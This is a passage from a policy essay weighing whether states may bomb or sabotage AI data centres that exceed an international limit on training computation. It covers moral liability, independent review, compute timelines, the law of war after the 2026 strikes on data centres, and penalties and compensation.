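That month, a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian resolution against the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, with 79 states in favour, 57 against and 42 abstaining. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives the count. The vote is only rough, indirect evidence of how many states might question enforcement, because the resolution expressly excludes military uses. But the 79 states that voted for it would probably ask whether the five had bombed the data centre to prevent a catastrophe or to keep the technology for themselves.

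Independent review would give the five a reply, especially if some of the reviewers came from countries without large AI companies. Whether the five kept to the limit themselves would probably matter more. If their own companies were training models ten times larger than the host's, even a flawless report on the raid would persuade very few people.

### Whether recklessness is enough for liability

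The host's engineers may mean well, and if they lost control of the system they would die with everyone else. Scher and colleagues want strikes to be available even against people who "wrongly perceive recklessly created artificial superintelligence" as beneficial. McMahan's clearest cases of liability to preventive attack, such as the enemy with a murder plan in his diary, involve an intention to kill, and it is less obvious that recklessness is enough to make someone liable.

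One argument that preventive force can be legitimate starts with a man who has loaded one chamber of a ten-chamber revolver and spun the cylinder. For a bet, he is about to point the gun at a stranger and pull the trigger, though he sincerely hopes it won't fire. If nothing else will stop him, the stranger may surely shoot him first, even though there is a 90% chance that the gun wouldn't have fired. He is liable to defensive force because he knowingly exposes her to a grave risk without a good enough reason.

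AI developers know about the risk too. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. They also cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. McMahan thinks even a careful driver is liable when her car goes out of control, so someone who knowingly risks billions of lives should be liable too.

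On the other side, experts disagree about the odds with AI, whereas the odds with a revolver are known. In the same survey, 62 per cent put the chance below one in ten. An engineer who has studied the arguments and thinks the danger is one in a million may be badly wrong without being reckless. McMahan's driver also becomes liable only when her car is heading for the pedestrian, not when she backs out of her garage. On Lee's view, which ties liability to causing harm, a project that has hurt nobody would still be closer to a bystander than to an attacker. If a large training run makes people liable to attack, then people at the laboratories in the five countries are liable too.

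The first argument is stronger in principle. People can wrong others by gambling with their lives, whatever they hope will happen. But the five would have to show that the gamble was unreasonable, and they can't do that with a probability that most experts dispute. An agreed limit makes this easier. If the host's government accepted the limit and the company secretly broke it, the company knew it was doing something its own country had forbidden as too dangerous, so the exact odds matter less. An outsider has accepted no limit, so the five would still have to show that the odds made its gamble unreasonable.

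Even then, different people would be liable to different harms. A company that endangers the public can quite easily forfeit its claim to keep its chips, but it takes far more for a person to forfeit their right not to be killed. The engineers who planned the secret run might share enough responsibility to forfeit that right, but the night guard and the cleaners would not.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the human right to life requires states to take precautions against AI catastrophes. On that view, a host government that lets a reckless project continue is breaking international law. But the same right protects the people in the building from arbitrary killing, and outside armed conflict it typically permits lethal force only against an imminent threat to life. The right to life is therefore a better argument for making the host regulate the company than for bombing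 the company.

### Reviewing a strike on an undeclared cluster

Suppose the host did join the agreement but hid the cluster, and the five bombed it. A commission arriving a week later would find some of the five's claims much easier to check than others.

| What the five claimed | What inspectors could examine | Could they settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The building held 10,000 H100s | Wreckage, serial numbers, sales records | Almost certainly |
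| The host had not declared them | The agreement's register of clusters | Yes |
| They were training a new model, not running an old one | Computer logs, saved copies of the model, staff | Only if enough records survived |
| The run had passed 10^24 operations | Electricity records and the same logs | Perhaps, within a range |
| The finished system could have destroyed humanity | Fragments of an unfinished system | No |

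The fourth claim shows how the outcome of a review could depend on a technical detail. Suppose electricity records show that the chips ran for 60 hours. If they ran at half their maximum speed, they performed about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly twice the limit. If they ran at a fifth of their maximum speed, the total was about 0.9 × 10^24 and the run was legal. Inspectors would need the logs to determine which figure is right, and the logs may have burned.

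The second claim is stronger. The draft requires states to declare every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, so inspectors could establish a violation by counting chips. Without an agreed limit, the five would have to claim that the system was going to be catastrophic. No commission could refute that, so the five could never lose a review, and winning one would not show that their use of force was justified.

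Exceeding a limit on training computation is poor evidence that an AI project is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before a system is trained, so they limit the computation used in training instead. They deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect danger. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit of 10^24 operations by the middle of 2025, and none of those models has destroyed humanity. If the limit had been in force and states had bombed every one of those projects, a commission that asked only whether each project had exceeded it would have found every raid justified.

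Breaking the limit would still justify some response, just as speeding does even when nobody gets hurt. Whether bombing was justified would depend on how dangerous this particular project looked when the five decided to attack. A commission could ask how far they thought the run would exceed the limit, and whether the company's earlier models had shown dangerous abilities. It should also examine whether the limit itself was still reasonable. The draft partly provides for this through tests on smaller models, to show whether the limits need to change, and a conference every three years. Without such checks, the five could rely on the limit and never have to defend the fear behind it.

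### Twenty-eight hours

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could run unmonitored under the draft, would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. They assume the chips run at half their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, it would take four years. The host has 625 times as many chips, so at the same 8-bit speed it could perform as many operations in about 28 hours (two years is about 17,500 hours, and 17,500 ÷ 625 = 28).

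The draft gives the host 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the five complained as the run began, the run would pass the limit within the 36 hours. Any cluster of more than about 2,300 chips could pass it within the five days.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
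| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

This seems to support the draft's exception for emergencies, but crossing the limit is not itself the catastrophe. If the danger begins at a hundred times the limit, the five have almost four months to argue their case. However, nobody knows where the danger begins, and the gap between that point and the limit may shrink. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, unless the draft's restrictions on research slowed the trend.

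The five could gain time by sharing evidence before any crisis. Under the draft, inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and parties would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If 10,000 chips went missing, reviewers could start asking questions while the host was still installing them. By the time the run began, a panel permanently on call would know most of the case. It could decide within a day whether the remaining evidence was credible, much as a duty judge does with an urgent warrant. This would work less well if the host had bought its chips years earlier or made its own.

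The five could also begin with something they can undo, such as the kind of cyberattack on a power plant that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if the five cut the power for ten days and turned out to be wrong, the company would lose about ten days of work and could claim compensation. The panel could examine the evidence during that time. Secretly corrupting the training run would be much less suitable, because the company might lose months of work without ever learning that it had grounds for a complaint.

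The five could usually wait ten days and still be able to bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues say nobody can yet defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. But the panel should decide before the system is finished, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive that could be carried out of the building.

Reversible measures have limits, though. Cutting off a power plant that also supplies a hospital would be neither harmless nor fully reversible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that sabotage may stop working as each side strengthens its defences and uses up its existing methods. The five might stop the cluster once or twice, but they could not expect to do it every month for years.

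### What happens when a data centre burns

States have already bombed data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, perhaps by a drone that landed nearby. *Clouds of war* (UNIDIR, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Four days later, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026).

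The fires in the Emirates cut people off from banking and food delivery, and the data centres were still not working normally on 11 March. Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* objects that an attacker must identify a target's role before attacking it. No public evidence shows that any army was using the sites. Moffet and Travers think the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes.

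The law of war would also apply to the five, because their raid would begin an armed conflict with the host. They could target the building only if it contributed effectively to military action, or was going to, and if destroying it offered a definite military advantage. On the prevailing view, attackers must treat a building as civilian if they are in doubt. A laboratory developing a weapon for the host's army could qualify as a target. The laboratory of a merely reckless company probably could not, because it contributes nothing to military action. Bombing it would then be unlawful even if the five did have a right to use force, however carefully their intelligence was reviewed.

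If part of the building did serve the army, a commission would have to decide whether damage to the rest counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel treat such a building as a single military target, so they count only harm to the people inside and to its surroundings. The International Committee of the Red Cross would also count damage to servers that only civilians use. The five and the commission would need to settle this before a raid, because whether the raid was proportionate could depend on it.

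Reviewers would also need to know who depended on the data centre. If a hospital lost its records and patients died, those deaths would count as long as the attackers could have foreseen them. Inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working, would not count. Just Security points out that outsiders can seldom find out which services a data centre hosts, so the five might honestly not have known, and a commission should ask what they did to find out.

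The benefits need the same scrutiny. Amazon keeps copies of data at several sites, so an attacker may gain little by destroying one site. If the host's company had saved its half-trained model elsewhere, the raid might have killed people and delayed the project only until the company found more chips.

Scher and colleagues chose not to require that AI data centres be far from cities, partly because they thought states could probably shut them down without much collateral damage. The fires in the Emirates make that look optimistic, at least for sites that also serve the public. Scher and colleagues also want states to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as other computers. This rule is meant to make inspections easier, but it would also help limit collateral damage, because fewer hospital records would be kept in buildings that might be bombed.

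### What a nuclear-armed permanent member could lose

If one of the five is a permanent member of the Security Council, nobody can force it to pay when the commission finds against it. The penalty therefore has to be something that other countries already control.

One possible penalty is to cut off the attacker's supply of chips. American AI companies depend on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines, and their suppliers could agree to stop deliveries after an adverse finding unless most of them voted to resume. Punishment would then be the default. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and would be under enormous pressure to vote to resume deliveries. China would have less to lose from a cutoff because it already faces restrictions on both chips and machines.

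Penalties also work badly when the feared harm is this large. A government that believes the data centre has a 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people expects 800 million deaths. At 0.1 per cent it still expects eight million. In either case it would readily agree to a $100 billion penalty, so its agreement would not show whether its evidence was good. A government that only wanted to ruin a competitor, and stood to gain $20 billion, would refuse if it expected to lose the review. Penalties could therefore deter some attacks made on a pretext, but hardly any made out of sincere but mistaken fear. Only people who can examine the evidence before an attack, and whom the government has agreed to wait for, could prevent those.

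Compensation for the victims is a more realistic demand, because it is cheap. If the five expected the raid to kill forty people who were not liable, they could deposit $1 million for each family beforehand, to be paid regardless of what the commission found. The total, $40 million, is about an eighth of what the chips cost. The deposit would deter nobody, but a permanent member might agree to it, and the families would not have to wait for a great power to admit it had been wrong.
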